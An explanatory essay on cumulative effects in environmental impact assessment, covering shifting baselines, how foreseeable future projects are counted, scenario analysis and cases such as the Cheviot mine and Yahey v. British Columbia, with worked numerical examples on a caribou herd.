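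Cost is a serious objection too. Ireland told the court that assessing very small areas of bog would end peat cutting there, because the assessment would cost too much for the likely return. The court answered that Ireland could have set several limits, with lower ones for sensitive places. That would have spared many small projects an assessment without exempting those on rare bogs.

Missing data does not fully justify ending a study at the edge of the existing maps. The herd's range extends beyond them, so the result is accurate only for the mapped part. The company may be acting honestly, and the extra surveys may be too expensive, but its consultants can still state this limit and estimate how the conclusion would change if the rest of the range were as disturbed as the mapped part, or twice as disturbed.

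Regulators can also review the choice of study area and time period, and in Canada the federal agency directs it from the start. If the data already exist, anyone can easily check a boundary by dividing the same loss by a different area. Otherwise, the regulator has to ask the company for more surveys or accept the boundary.

Official review doesn't guarantee consistency, however. A practitioner writing in IEMA's *Impact Assessment Outlook Journal*, a British professional publication, describes two applications for which the case officers specified different numbers of other developments to count. Discussions with the officers changed neither position. One officer insisted on the longer list as the cautious choice, and the applicant with the shorter list was understandably reluctant to lengthen it.

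Review is also less useful if the reviewer wants the project to go ahead. Municipalities and provinces in the Flemish region of Belgium used to decide whether their own projects needed a full assessment. They lost that power after a ruling by the EU's highest court in May 2025 and a Belgian judgment that September, according to Chambers' *Municipalities provinces no longer authorised to make decisions regarding their own projects*.

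## What does measuring from an already damaged baseline leave out?

The invented copper mine and all other disturbances would together take 40 per cent of the caribou herd's range, but roads and seismic lines had taken 32 per cent before the company applied. Measured from today's range, the total is only 8 per cent, well below the 35 per cent at which the herd starts to decline. Consultants who report 8 per cent may have mapped every road correctly, but they have treated the old damage as part of the existing landscape and left it out of the total. The mine's own share is 0.6 per cent either way, so only the total is wrong.

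The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the US government's land, takes a similar approach in *Cumulative Impacts*, a section of one of its environmental reviews. It says the effects of past and present actions "are captured in the baseline conditions" described in an earlier chapter, and refers to an appendix for future projects. This is harmless if the earlier chapter records how much has already been lost. But a chapter can accurately describe a forest as it is today without mentioning that it was once four times as large.

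McCold and Holman, whose study of 89 short American reviews came up earlier, recommended in *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments* that agencies identify past, present and foreseeable actions at the same time as the proposed one. McCold later wrote *Including Past and Present Impacts in Cumulative Impact Assessment* (1996) with J. W. Saulsbury at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They argued that assessors should count the effects of past and present actions towards the cumulative effect instead of treating them as part of the baseline. Otherwise those effects can never contribute to a finding of significance, however large they are.

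In the official memorandum *Guidance on the Consideration of Past Actions in Cumulative Effects Analysis*, Connaughton (2005) addressed how extensively American agencies had to analyse past actions. Connaughton chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, which has since withdrawn the memorandum.

The Mackenzie Valley Environmental Impact Review Board, a regulator in Canada's Northwest Territories, has adopted a rule close to McCold and Saulsbury's position. Alan Ehrlich, who manages impact assessment for the board, describes it in *When projects change after assessment* (2022). In its 2021 instructions for a mine at Pine Point, the board required the company to measure cumulative effects against conditions before those effects began, "rather than against existing conditions". The project's own effects have a separate baseline. For the caribou herd, this would mean reporting the mine's 0.6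 per cent as a change from today and the 40 per cent as a change from an undisturbed range.

The board had reason to be explicit, because companies and agencies had used the same words in different ways. In the clean-up of the Giant Mine, "baseline" meant conditions after the mine had closed, and "background" meant conditions beyond its influence, which were probably similar to those before it opened. When the board assessed a change to the Diavik diamond mine, it almost reversed the terms, using "baseline" for the state before any industry and "background" for the present, disturbed state. The company behind the Jay diamond mine used "baseline" both for the state before all development and for the state after a large mine had opened. A reader who applies one report's definition to another could badly misjudge the damage.

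### How a baseline moves

Fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the general problem in a one-page article, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation of fisheries scientists tended to accept the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal, and measured any decline from there. As stocks shrank and older scientists retired, the stock size considered normal shrank too.

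*Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) applies the idea to snapper, a fish caught around New Zealand. Young snapper are missing from important nursery areas that people regard as healthy, which seems paradoxical. The study found that the fish have shifted from low-salinity estuaries to saltier marine water, and it attributes the shift to the degradation of the estuaries. Their absence makes sense if the nurseries were already damaged when people formed their idea of a healthy one.

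Ehrlich thinks something similar happened at Diavik. At the original hearings in 1998, Indigenous elders spoke from experience about life on the island where the company wanted to mine. By the time the company proposed a major change in 2018, those elders had died, and a generation had grown up knowing the island as an industrial site. Some matters were less controversial the second time, and Ehrlich suggests that this changed frame of reference was part of the reason.

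This is one participant's impression, and the case also includes evidence against it. In 2018, Indigenous groups still described the area's high cultural value, drawing on knowledge passed down through generations, and their evidence was important in the board's judgement of significance. A community that deliberately preserves its memory of a place can resist the shift. In two other cases, the board required mining companies to support cultural camps on the land so that families would keep using and knowing it.

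Assessors can produce the same result even when everyone remembers the earlier conditions. If each company measures harm against conditions on the day it applies, the baseline moves with each application, perhaps every few years instead of once a generation. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with one that already has it.

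Ehrlich compares a mine that grows through amendments to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time until none of the originals remained. A mining company can raise its waste dams, change its power supply and extend its site, and assess each change against the mine as it then stands. The people who accepted the original mine might have refused the final one if the company had proposed it all at once. For large amendments, the board has therefore treated the original mine as a past project and assessed its effects together with those of the amendment.

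### Ten projects and one population

Suppose a population of 10,000 animals has fallen to 2,000. Ten companies then build projects one after another. Each project removes 5 per cent of the remaining animals, and the population does not recover in between. Every company correctly reports a loss of 5 per cent, but after the tenth project only 2,000 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1,200, animals are left. This is 40 per cent fewer than when the first company applied, and 12 per cent of the original population.

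Dividing each loss by the original population doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the later losses look even smaller. The first project removes 100 animals, which is 1 per cent of 10,000. The tenth removes 63, or 0.6 per cent. If changes under 1 per cent are conventionally treated as insignificant, the last nine projects would all pass. The original population is useful for describing the population's current condition, but it is a poor baseline for measuring one project's share of the loss.

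Developers can fix this omission by reporting the population's current state as well as the further decline their project would cause. The first company would write that the population stands at 20 per cent of its original size and that the project would reduce it to 19. The tenth would report a fall from 12.6 per cent to 12. Each project would still look small, but a regulator could at least see that the population is in trouble.

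If biologists know that this population cannot sustain itself below a certain size, say 1,500 animals, the company can also report how much of the remaining margin above that size its project would use up.

| Project | Animals before | Animals lost | Share of current population | Share of original population | Share of margin above 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1.0% | 20% |
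| 3rd | 1,805 | 90 | 5% | 0.9% | 30% |
| 5th | 1,629 | 81 | 5% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 6th | 1,548 | 77 | 5% | 0.8% | More than all of it |
| 10th | 1,260 | 63 | 5% | 0.6% | No margin left |

The share of the margin that a loss uses up rises as the danger grows, while the other two percentages stay level or fall. A loss of 100 animals would have used up about 1 per cent of the margin when there were 10,000, but it uses up a fifth when there are 2,000.

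### Already over the limit, or pushed over it

The sixth project in the table reduces the population from 1,548 animals to 1,470, which takes it below the threshold. By the tenth project, the population is already well below it. Both companies could truthfully write that their project "would contribute to a significant cumulative effect", but the regulator could keep the population above the threshold by refusing the sixth project, while refusing the tenth would only leave it at 1,260. Recovery would then require repairing older damage, and who should do that is a separate question.

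Other phrases are just as ambiguous. Suppose the tenth company writes that its project "would not result in significant cumulative effects". This could mean that the population is healthy, that it is in serious trouble but already was before the company arrived, or that the company's share of the trouble is small. An assessor can remove the ambiguity by reporting the population without the project, the population with it, and the threshold.

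A regulator who refuses only projects that push a population below the threshold would refuse the sixth project and any later one of the same size, so the population would stay at 1,548. But if the population had started at 1,400, it would already have been below the threshold, and the regulator would approve every project, leaving the animals in the worst condition unprotected.

The Government of British Columbia's *Cumulative Effects Analysis Guidance for Qualified Environmental Professionals* (2026) avoids this problem. It applies to consultants who prepare applications for projects that do not need a full assessment under the province's main assessment law. They report a valued component's current condition across the wider region and the past and present activities that caused it, and the level of existing risk determines how much mitigation is appropriate. They are not supposed to ask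 whether one project pushes the component over a threshold, because a single activity often would not, and because the province's regional assessments are too coarse to measure its effect.

The province also warns that risk can change substantially while the official rating stays the same. In the table, for example, projects seven to ten reduce the population from 1,470 to about 1,200, but it would probably be rated "high risk" throughout. A weakness of the approach is that consultants may describe a project's remaining contribution in words alone, so a regulator could approve all ten projects, each with suitable mitigation, without ever receiving a figure for their combined effect.

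### Does a damaged place have less to lose?

A company that wants to build in a damaged place can argue that there is little left to harm. Its opponents can answer that the place is less able to absorb more damage. Either can be true, depending on how harm rises with stress. The tenth impassable dam on a salmon river does no further harm, but in Duinker and Greig's stream, the second company to draw water causes all the harm.

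Many valued components probably pass through both conditions. Extra stress does little harm while the margin is wide, a great deal near the threshold, and little again once almost nothing remains. Duinker and Greig mention the predator pit, in which prey become so scarce relative to their predators that predation alone keeps their numbers down. They also point to north Atlantic cod, which fishing pushed into a state from which recovery is difficult. In cases like these, the argument that there is little left to lose becomes true only after the most damaging stage has passed.

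The company has a better argument if it is choosing between sites. Suppose caribou already avoid the land along a busy road. A mine beside the road would take little additional habitat, while the same mine in undisturbed forest would take 28 square kilometres. So putting new industry on damaged land can be sensible, but that doesn't make the total habitat loss acceptable. The calculation also assumes that the road will stay. If someone later closed and replanted it, the caribou could return to the land along it, except around the mine.

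In its guidance, British Columbia takes the view that damage reduces the capacity to absorb more. Where existing risk is higher, the province considers more mitigation and "more conservative approaches" appropriate. But if grizzly bears have already disappeared from the project area, consultants need not consider cumulative effects on them any further. The expected caution therefore increases as bears become scarcer, then ends once they are gone. A project cannot kill bears that are not there, but a new road could still make their return less likely.

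The guidance is also unclear about how much improvement to seek. Consultants can propose measures that reduce risk or only keep it at its current level. For a population at a fifth of its original size, keeping risk at its current level would make the damaged condition the standard after all. But the province does ask consultants to consider whether the measures support its stated objectives for the component, so how much improvement they should seek may depend on whether those objectives include recovery.

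### The case for looking forward

Duinker and Greig take a different approach from McCold and Saulsbury. They describe impact assessment as a way to tell decision-makers the likely consequences of their options, and they compare a future with the project to one without it. Animals that died decades ago are missing from both futures, whether or not a mine is approved, so they drop out of the comparison. If past effects cannot be undone, assessors should spend their limited time and money on the effects that a decision can still change.

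This is a strong argument about the increment, and it avoids the awkward question of which past date to use. If nobody counted the population at its largest, the oldest reliable survey might have found 6,000 animals instead of 10,000. The population would then stand at a third of its recorded size instead of a fifth, even though the current number of animals was the same. An earlier date isn't always better, because the climate may have changed so much that the land could no longer support the old population. The margin of 500 animals above the threshold is the same whichever date the assessor picks.

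Looking forward also means accounting for changes already under way. Suppose roads built ten years ago are still causing the population to fall by 3 per cent a year. In another ten years there would be about 1,475 animals, below the threshold, even if nobody built anything more. An assessor who used today's 2,000 as the baseline would miss this decline, which a proper projection of the future without the project would include.

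But an assessor who compares a project with a threshold still takes account of past losses, even if the report doesn't describe them, because the margin is only 500 animals after the loss of 8,000. The limit on total stress that Duinker and Greig want also covers stress from roads built long ago. If the assessor has the present condition, its trend and the threshold, the assessor can leave out the history of each past project.

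Some harm from past activities can still be stopped, even though the animals already killed cannot be brought back. An old road, for example, goes on doing harm for as long as it stays open. British Columbia gives closing or reclaiming existing roads as an example of how a company could reduce the cumulative risk of death for grizzly bears. A forward-looking assessment can include repairing old damage among the options it compares, so the assessor needs to know which past activities are still causing harm.

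To determine the threshold, biologists may also need records from when the population was larger, so they can work out how it responds to losses. Where they cannot determine one, companies sometimes ask the public what is acceptable. Duinker and Greig think this helps little with plants and animals, and quote a colleague's observation that the supposed threshold is often the point at which the public becomes "adequately alarmed". Such a threshold is subject to Pauly's problem, because people who have never known more than 2,000 animals may not be alarmed until far fewer remain.

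## Why are other companies' future projects left out?

Assessors can see existing roads and seismic lines on aerial photographs, but a mine that another company may open in ten years is at most a plan, so they need a rule for deciding which plans to count. The usual rule considers each project separately and drops those that look doubtful. This is reasonable for any single project, but it can badly understate the total when many projects are doubtful.

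### Certain, reasonably foreseeable and hypothetical projects

Canadian guidance sorts future projects by how far they have progressed, and the 1999 policy of the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency let assessors omit hypothetical ones. Under the agency's 2018 guidance on the 2012 Act, an assessment had to include any project that was certain, meaning that it had at least some of its approvals or that work on the site had begun. A project was reasonably foreseeable if, for example, its owner had announced it, regulators were reviewing it, or it appeared in a published development plan that authorities had approved or probably would. Assessments should "generally" include these projects too, while anything less advanced was in effect hypothetical.

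Anyone can check these tests because they depend mostly on documents, but a project's progress through the paperwork is a poor guide to how likely it is to go ahead. A company may announce a mine and never raise the money for it. In a forest that a timber company has managed for decades, logging in 2040 may be almost certain, even though nobody will approve the individual blocks until shortly beforehand.

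### Ten unlikely projects

Suppose ten companies are each considering a project in the same region, and each project independently has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead. An assessor who takes them one at a time can fairly call each one unlikely and leave it out, so the assessment counts none. On average, though, three will go ahead, and the chance of at least one going ahead is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

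The omission matters most near a threshold. Suppose existing development has disturbed 30 per cent of a caribou herd's range, the herd declines once disturbance exceeds 35 per cent, and each of the ten projects would disturb another 2 per cent. An eleventh company now applies to build a project of the same size. Its consultants leave out the other ten, report a total of 32 per cent and conclude that the herd is safe.

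If the regulator approves this project, any two of the other ten would take the total above 35 per cent, and there is an 85 per cent chance that at least two go ahead. If the regulator refuses it, at least three of the others would have to go ahead, and the chance of that is 62 per cent. Approval therefore adds 23 percentage points to the chance that the herd declines, but the assessment does not include this risk.

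Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure of 30 per cent. If each project had only a 10 per cent chance of opening, there would still be a 65 per cent chance of at least one opening. The assumption that the projects are independent matters more. If all ten are coal mines waiting for the same rise in the price of coal, perhaps either all of them will open or none will. At 30 per cent each, three would still open on average, but the chance of at least one opening would be only 30 per cent. If the price did rise, more than half of the herd's range would be disturbed.

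The same rule can overstate harm. If ten projects each had a 70 per cent chance of being built and the assessor counted them all as foreseeable, the assessment would include three too many on average. Whether the rule understates the total therefore depends on the mix of projects. In a study that looks 25 years ahead, it probably understates the total, because few companies apply for permits that early.

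### What other companies do not disclose

An assessor who wants to include a rival's project may know little more than its name. Duinker and Greig point out that companies keep some plans confidential and haven't yet worked out the details of others. They know of practitioners who couldn't obtain other companies' plans, had "no appetite to invent details", and so couldn't do a serious cumulative assessment. An AI developer has a similar difficulty with rivals' unreleased models.

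Consultants are understandably reluctant to make up a figure for the waste water from a rival's mine, because the rival may dispute it and the consultants' client may have to defend it at a public hearing.

The Canadian agency suggested borrowing data from a similar project elsewhere. For example, if a company has announced a gold mine but published no design, the assessor can assume it will have an open pit, a mill, a waste storage site and a water treatment plant, and use the known effects of an existing gold mine. The agency advised caution, since the two mines may differ in geology or in how they process ore. Duinker and Greig would also require companies to share their plans for relevant future developments.

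### The Cheviot mine

Borrowed data became an issue in court after Cardinal River Coals proposed the Cheviot mine, next to Jasper National Park in Alberta. The company planned to dig 30 or more open pits, build roads and rail lines, and leave millions of tonnes of waste rock in stream valleys and elsewhere on the site. A joint federal-Alberta panel reviewed the project and recommended approval in June 1997.

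Timber companies were also planning to log the surrounding forest. Their plans were not public and Cardinal River Coals could not get them released, so it estimated the effects of logging from data on another watershed, Tri-Creeks. Six other mining projects in the area had reached preliminary disclosure, an early step in Alberta's approval process. The panel had not obtained all the available information about mining either.

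The federal fisheries minister authorised the mine in August 1998, and five environmental groups challenged the decision. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Alberta Wilderness Assn. v. Cardinal River Coals Ltd* (1999), Justice Douglas Campbell cancelled the authorisation. He held that the panel, rather than the company, had the duty to gather the information. The panel had to demand any relevant document it knew existed, and had the legal power to do so even if the document was confidential. Campbell also faulted the panel for not comparing the open pits with underground mining, and for apparently never considering a submission from one of the groups.

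The ruling does not bar borrowed data in general. The timber companies had actual plans, which the panel could have compelled them to produce. The agency's later advice on borrowed data was for projects about which little information exists.

Cardinal River Coals appealed but did not submit its arguments in time, so the appeal court dismissed the case in February 2000, according to the Alberta Wilderness Association's *Federal Court Dismisses Company’s Appeal of Cheviot Ruling* (2000). The hearings reopened the following month. Weldwood, by far the largest timber company in the area, voluntarily supplied its plans, including a draft it would not normally have made public before the province approved it.

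The second report of the EUB-CEAA Joint Review Panel (2000) records that the companies and the environmental groups still disagreed about how much of the planned logging to count. Cardinal River Coals had used 4,686 hectares of approved logging to study the effects on grizzly bears. Critics pointed out that the schedule up to 2025 contained another 27,017 hectares that the province had not yet approved, so the company had counted only about 15 per cent of the total. The company had also projected logging roads from a plan that ended in 2007, although the assessment ran to 2025. After criticism at the hearing, it extended its projections and estimated that the unapproved logging would require 297 to 560 kilometres of additional road.

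Oil and gas companies had no comparable long-term plans, so Cardinal River Coals surveyed eight of them. Their answers suggested at least 15 to 20 new wells a year over the next five years, in an area that then had 64. Nobody could say where the wells would be, but Cardinal River Coals estimated that they might require another 786 kilometres of road over 25 years. Dr Ross, a consultant to the panel, noticed that much of the assessment nevertheless seemed to be based on oil and gas activity ending in 2008, while the grizzly bear analysis was based on it continuing to 2025.

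In September 2000 the panel recommended approval again. It was satisfied that it now had the available information, but shared Ross's concern that parts of the assessment might rest on different assumptions about logging. It also concluded that, without protective measures, there was a significant risk of harm across the region "with or without the Project", and it relied on regional planning to protect the bears. The Government of Canada accepted that the mine could proceed if the company carried out the panel's mitigation measures and obtained the necessary permits.

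The lawsuit thus led to a fuller assessment but the same recommendation. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the missing projects would not have justified refusing the mine or the panel was inclined to approve it whatever the new figures were. But the second review makes it harder to argue that confidentiality can't be overcome, since Weldwood produced its plans once the panel insisted on seeing them.

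### Projects that lead to other projects

If a mining company builds a road into a roadless forest, loggers, hunters and anglers may use it too. Assessors call this induced development. In its 2018 guidance, the Canadian agency told them to include it if it was certain or reasonably foreseeable, and gave the example of housing that people might build because a project had gone ahead. Its tests for foreseeable projects covered any development that the project needed to operate or make money, or that the project would make possible.

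Leaving out induced development is worse than leaving out an unrelated mine, because the assessor gets the project's own increment wrong as well as the total. Suppose the access road to the invented copper mine lets a timber company log 2 per cent of the caribou's range, or 100 square kilometres. If nobody would have logged there otherwise, the mine's increment is 2.6 per cent instead of 0.6. If the timber company would have built its own road a few years later, the mine has only made the damage happen sooner. So the assessor has to judge what would have happened without the mine, and a company seeking approval has a reason to believe that the loggers would have come anyway.

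Cardinal River Coals described recreation around Cheviot as an "induced action" that was uncertain, dispersed and the responsibility of regional land agencies. It still made a forecast, after talking to officials, researchers, local businesses and user groups. It assumed growth of 3 per cent a year, which would roughly double recreation in the area over 25 years. The panel accepted these opinions as the best available estimate. It thought easier access could lead to enough fishing to harm fish populations across the region, but expected fisheries managers to prevent this by tightening the rules.

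### What American agencies can now leave out

The US Supreme Court has reduced the duty to consider induced development. Its ruling concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in northeastern Utah. A federal appeals court had overturned the Surface Transportation Board's approval of the railway because the board had not adequately considered the additional oil drilling at one end or the refining at the other.

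In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that the appeals court should have deferred to the board, and that the law did not require the board to consider drilling and refining projects separate in time or place from the railway. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, explain that agencies may also leave out the effects of such projects if they are outside the agency's control. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result in a separate opinion.

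The ruling makes foreseeability much less important. A federal agency may fully expect that a new road will bring in loggers, but it doesn't have to study the logging if that is a separate project. *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, states that this applies to projects the proposed one might lead to.

The railway case was about projects that the railway might encourage. The duty to count unrelated projects, such as a rival's mine in the same valley, came mainly from the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations. No government-wide regulation has imposed it since the Council withdrew them. Agencies can still choose to study other companies' projects, and the Supreme Court's instruction that courts defer to agencies should protect that choice too. But an applicant who wants a narrow study now has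 a much stronger legal argument for one.

### Is it more cautious to leave doubtful projects out?

Companies have serious reasons for wanting assessors to count only firm plans. A regulator who counts speculative projects might refuse a mine that would create jobs, to leave room for mines that nobody ever builds. A company could also abuse the system by announcing a large project it has no intention of building. If a herd can tolerate only a little more disturbance, that announcement could make a competitor's application look dangerous.

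Duinker and Greig acknowledge that a company may also legitimately ask why it should have to study other developers' future projects, when those developers will eventually assess them with better information. The Cheviot panel was sympathetic to a similar complaint. It did not think it fair to make one coal company monitor human and wildlife use of the mountain passes into Jasper National Park, since most of the activities had nothing to do with the company's mine, and it recommended that the federal parks agency do the monitoring instead.

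Waiting for the later assessments, however, can leave less room to limit the total harm. By the time the second company applied to take water from Duinker and Greig's stream, the first had already used up more than half of what the fish could spare. Leaving a project out is also a forecast, because the total is then correct only if the project never happens. In the example of the ten projects, an assessor who counts none is assuming an outcome with a probability of 3 per cent. A company's objection to speculation therefore applies to leaving projects out as well.

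An assessor can estimate some effects of unknown projects without knowing their exact locations. Cardinal River Coals could estimate the total length of new roads without knowing where any well would be, which is enough to roughly estimate disturbance across a bear population's range. That total would be little help in predicting how much mud will wash into a particular stream. For effects that depend on exact locations, the companies are right that a detailed forecast would be mostly invented.

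### Comparing several futures

Duinker and Greig propose that assessors use scenario analysis, which compares several plausible futures, instead of looking for one correct list of future projects. The assessor describes each future in enough detail to estimate its effects, includes every kind of activity that might put serious pressure on the valued component, and looks far enough ahead to include slow changes. The assessor then estimates the component's condition in each future, with and without the proposed project.

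In the earlier example, 30 per cent of the herd's range is already disturbed. The new project and each of the ten possible ones would disturb 2 per cent of the range, and the threshold is 35 per cent.

| Scenario | Other projects built | Range disturbed without the new project | Range disturbed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 0 | 30% | 32% |
| Slow growth | 2 | 34% | 36% |
| Steady growth | 3 | 36% | 38% |
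| Boom | 7 | 44% | 46% |

In a slump, approving the project is safe for the herd. Under slow growth, the regulator's decision on the project determines whether the herd stays below the threshold. Under steady growth or a boom, refusing this project would not be enough, and the regulator would have to limit the others too. The regulator could also approve the project and withhold permits for later ones, but would first need to know there was room for only one more.

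An assessor limited to one forecast would probably choose steady growth, because three is the most likely number of projects. The regulator would then learn only that the herd will pass the threshold with or without the new project, which makes refusal look pointless. But slow growth is almost as likely, and in that case refusal would keep the herd below the threshold.

Canadian guidance favoured a single forecast. The agency's 1999 policy, following the manual by Hegmann and colleagues, recommended choosing future projects that reflect "the most likely future scenario". At Cheviot, Ross supported the company's attempt to forecast the most likely course of logging, and the panel thought steady growth was the most likely course for oil and gas. Duinker and Greig think it is almost impossible to say confidently how likely a scenario is. They think an assessment is "doomed" if it takes a short,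 narrow view and settles on one most likely future.

Scenarios also work well for projects that depend on one another. In a coal boom, all ten mines might open together, and an assessor can describe that future without working out how their probabilities are related. At Cheviot, some participants worried about a surge in other activity during the life of the mine. The panel dismissed this because it had no evidence that a surge was likely. With scenarios, the company could have estimated what a surge would do to the bears, and the panel could have decided whether the danger was serious enough to plan for.

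There is much less evidence on how well the method works in practice. Greig and Duinker set it out with a colleague in a 2004 report for the Canadian agency, and in 2007 wrote another for the panel reviewing the Mackenzie Gas Project in northern Canada. In their article on the failings of Canadian practice, they complain that most assessors have trivialised the task, but give no example of a decision that scenarios changed. In its 2018 guidance, the Canadian agency mentions scenarios as one way to set the period of a study and describes them as well suited to places where regional data already exist. Many regions lack such data, which would be expensive for a single company to collect.

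Scenarios don't remove the author's discretion either. A company's consultants could compare three futures in which very little happens, and the result would look more thorough than a single forecast but be just as misleading. Duinker and Greig want other people to help create the scenarios, which would make this harder. Even then, a regulator who receives four different totals has to decide how much weight to give the worst one, which the company will probably call speculative.

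## What changes when the assessor has no authority over the other sources of harm?

Suppose the copper company's consultants avoid all the errors described so far and report that disturbance will reach 40 per cent of the caribou herd's range, above the threshold of 35 per cent. The company still can't do much to reduce the total, because it has no authority over the other sources of disturbance.

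Existing roads and seismic lines have taken 32 per cent of the caribou range, the copper mine would take 0.6 per cent, and the planned airport and second mine would take 7.4 per cent. People could reduce the harm from any of these, but the company controls only the copper mine. Cancelling it would free 28 of the roughly 250 square kilometres needed to get back to the threshold. Replanting seismic lines would be enough if caribou returned to about a sixth of the land they have lost, but the lines belong to other companies.

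A company usually cannot control other sources of harm. This is a good reason to limit what a regulator orders it to repair, but it doesn't justify limiting what its consultants report, since they can describe a road without having the power to close it. The regulator also needs the total to decide whether the herd can tolerate another mine. Yet companies often conclude from their lack of control that only their own share needs judging.

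### How this affects mitigation and significance

A company offers the mitigation it can deliver, such as a halt to blasting in the calving season. Kennett (1999), a researcher at the Canadian Institute of Resources Law, pointed out in *Towards a New Paradigm for Cumulative Effects Management* that the most effective measure is often to regulate other developments, which the company and its regulator may have little control over. For example, a government could make companies share one corridor for their roads and pipelines, but only if it chose the corridor before they built. Once they had built, it could only close roads or restrict hunting.

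A regulator who reviews one application at a time also cannot approve a clean new plant on condition that another owner's older, dirtier plant closes. Earlier applicants keep their approvals, and Kennett warned that this may encourage developers to race for approval before the total harm reaches a threshold.

The company's limited control also affects which effects it calls significant. In the assessment of the Terra Nova offshore oil project, the developer counted an effect as significant if it reached 1 per cent of a population or of the environment's carrying capacity, or affected a valued or endangered species. In 1997 the review panel called these definitions "blunt instruments" and said they failed to deal properly with cumulative impacts. It recommended a workshop instead of proposing better definitions.

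Kennett doubted that a company could set a better test by itself. A mining company has no mandate to decide whether losing half the grizzly bear habitat in a region is significant, because the answer depends partly on how many bears live nearby and how much the public values them. Where no threshold exists, the manual by Hegmann and colleagues lets consultants propose one, consult other people, or leave the judgement to the regulator. Kennett found none of these satisfactory. The first makes the company answer a question of public policy, the second makes it organise the debate about that question, and the third leaves everyone without guidance until the regulator decides.

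### Why nobody wants to pay first

Suppose a measure costs 100 and prevents harm worth 300, spread equally over ten parties. Society gains 200. But the party that pays for the measure receives only 30 of the benefit, so it loses 70, while each of the other nine gains 30 without paying.

If all ten could take such a measure and did, each would pay 100 and receive 300, for a net gain of 200. But each would gain even more if only the others paid.

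| Other parties that take the measure | Result for a party that also takes it | Result for a party that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −70 | 0 |
| 4 | +50 | +120 |
| 9 | +200 | +270 |

Each party is always better off by 70 if it refuses, so ten self-interested parties would take no measures and gain nothing. Economists call this a collective action problem, and AI developers make a similar argument about safeguards that their rivals don't adopt. An enforceable agreement to split the costs would solve it. A party would also take measures voluntarily if it suffered more than a third of the harm, because its own benefit would then exceed the cost of 100.

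Environmental data poses the same problem. Kennett noted that the first company in an undeveloped region may have to pay for surveys that later make its competitors' permits cheaper.

The company also bears the full cost of a candid finding of large cumulative harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the mine is worth 500 to the company, and reporting the full total raises the chance of refusal by 20 percentage points. The expected cost to the company is 100. If the report leads the regulator to prevent harm worth 300, and the company receives a tenth of that benefit, its net expected loss is 70. The consultants can avoid that loss without lying, by choosing a larger study area or leaving out a doubtful project, and they can defend either choice.

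If someone checks the work, a 14 per cent chance of losing the whole mine in court because of a poor assessment would also cost the company an expected 70, cancelling the advantage of understating the harm. Once the company has a permit, a candid report on the herd may benefit it by keeping competitors out.

There is some evidence that companies worry about this. In Brescia, Grant and Williams (2026), *Cumulative Effects*, a panel at that year's international conference on impact assessment, the Australian consultant Jenny Pope said that proponents complained that thresholds were unclear, but also feared that officials would refuse a project for exceeding one. Her account doesn't establish that this fear changes what the companies' consultants write, and those consultants might also understate harm because the companies pay them.

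### Yahey v. British Columbia

The Blueberry River First Nations' complaint about industrial development led to a trial that ran from May 2019 to November 2020. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, which protected their right to hunt, trap and fish, except on land the government might "take up" for purposes such as settlement, mining and lumbering. The province argued that meaningful rights remained despite the land it had taken up.

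Blueberry River challenged the combined effect of wells, logging, dams, farms and roads across a claimed territory of about 38,000 square kilometres, whereas earlier treaty rights cases had mostly concerned a single permit or rule. *B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty rights* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the first time a Canadian court found that the cumulative effects of many policies and permitted projects had infringed treaty rights.

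In the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke accepted these figures for the share of the territory close to a disturbance:

| Data from | Within 250 metres | Within 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

These percentages count all land within 250 metres of a disturbance, so a seismic line 5 metres wide, which clears half a hectare per kilometre, counts as about 50 hectares per kilometre. The 2018 data also included trails and communities that the 2016 figures left out, so not all of the increase was new development. The province called the data unreliable and argued that people could still hunt in a clearcut. Burke replied that most of the data came from the province, whose witnesses had called the 2018 set the best available, and that the numbers were significant in either set.

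Less than 14 per cent of the territory was intact forest, compared with 60 per cent of the whole province. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79 to 93 per cent of the area used by one caribou herd was disturbed. Canada's federal guideline for such herds is no more than 35 per cent, a level at which a herd has only a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. Burke also heard Blueberry River members describe how much harder it had become to hunt and trap, and concluded that "the tipping point has been reached".

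### A permitting system in which nobody checked the total

An oil and gas company had to buy the right to the gas underground from a provincial ministry, then get a permit from the Oil and Gas Commission for the work on the surface. The ministry assumed that its sales could not affect treaty rights because they authorised no surface activity, and it relied on the commission to protect those rights. Burke found that this left "a gap through which Blueberry's rights have fallen", because each body believed the other was considering treaty rights or cumulative effects more than it was.

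The commission had a tool for cumulative effects, called Area Based Analysis, which added each new disturbance to the existing total and compared the result with a threshold. But it measured old forest across a unit of about eight million hectares, more than twice the size of Blueberry River's territory. The community's lawyers pointed out that companies could cut every old tree in the territory without reaching the threshold. Rachel Holt, the community's technical representative, testified that the tool rated old forest as "normal" in a watershed where only about 1 per cent of the land was old forest.

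Reaching a threshold would not have stopped anything either, because it would have led only to more information and another review. The tool also left out planned development and the zones that animals avoid around disturbances.

Blueberry River had to raise its objections one application at a time. Its lands department had three staff, and one weekly report listed 45 active applications in just the zone nearest its core territory. Companies sometimes applied for one segment of a much larger project, and the commission then consulted less thoroughly on the later expansions. When the community asked about cumulative effects, officials sent identical template letters that referred it to other agencies or to the tool.

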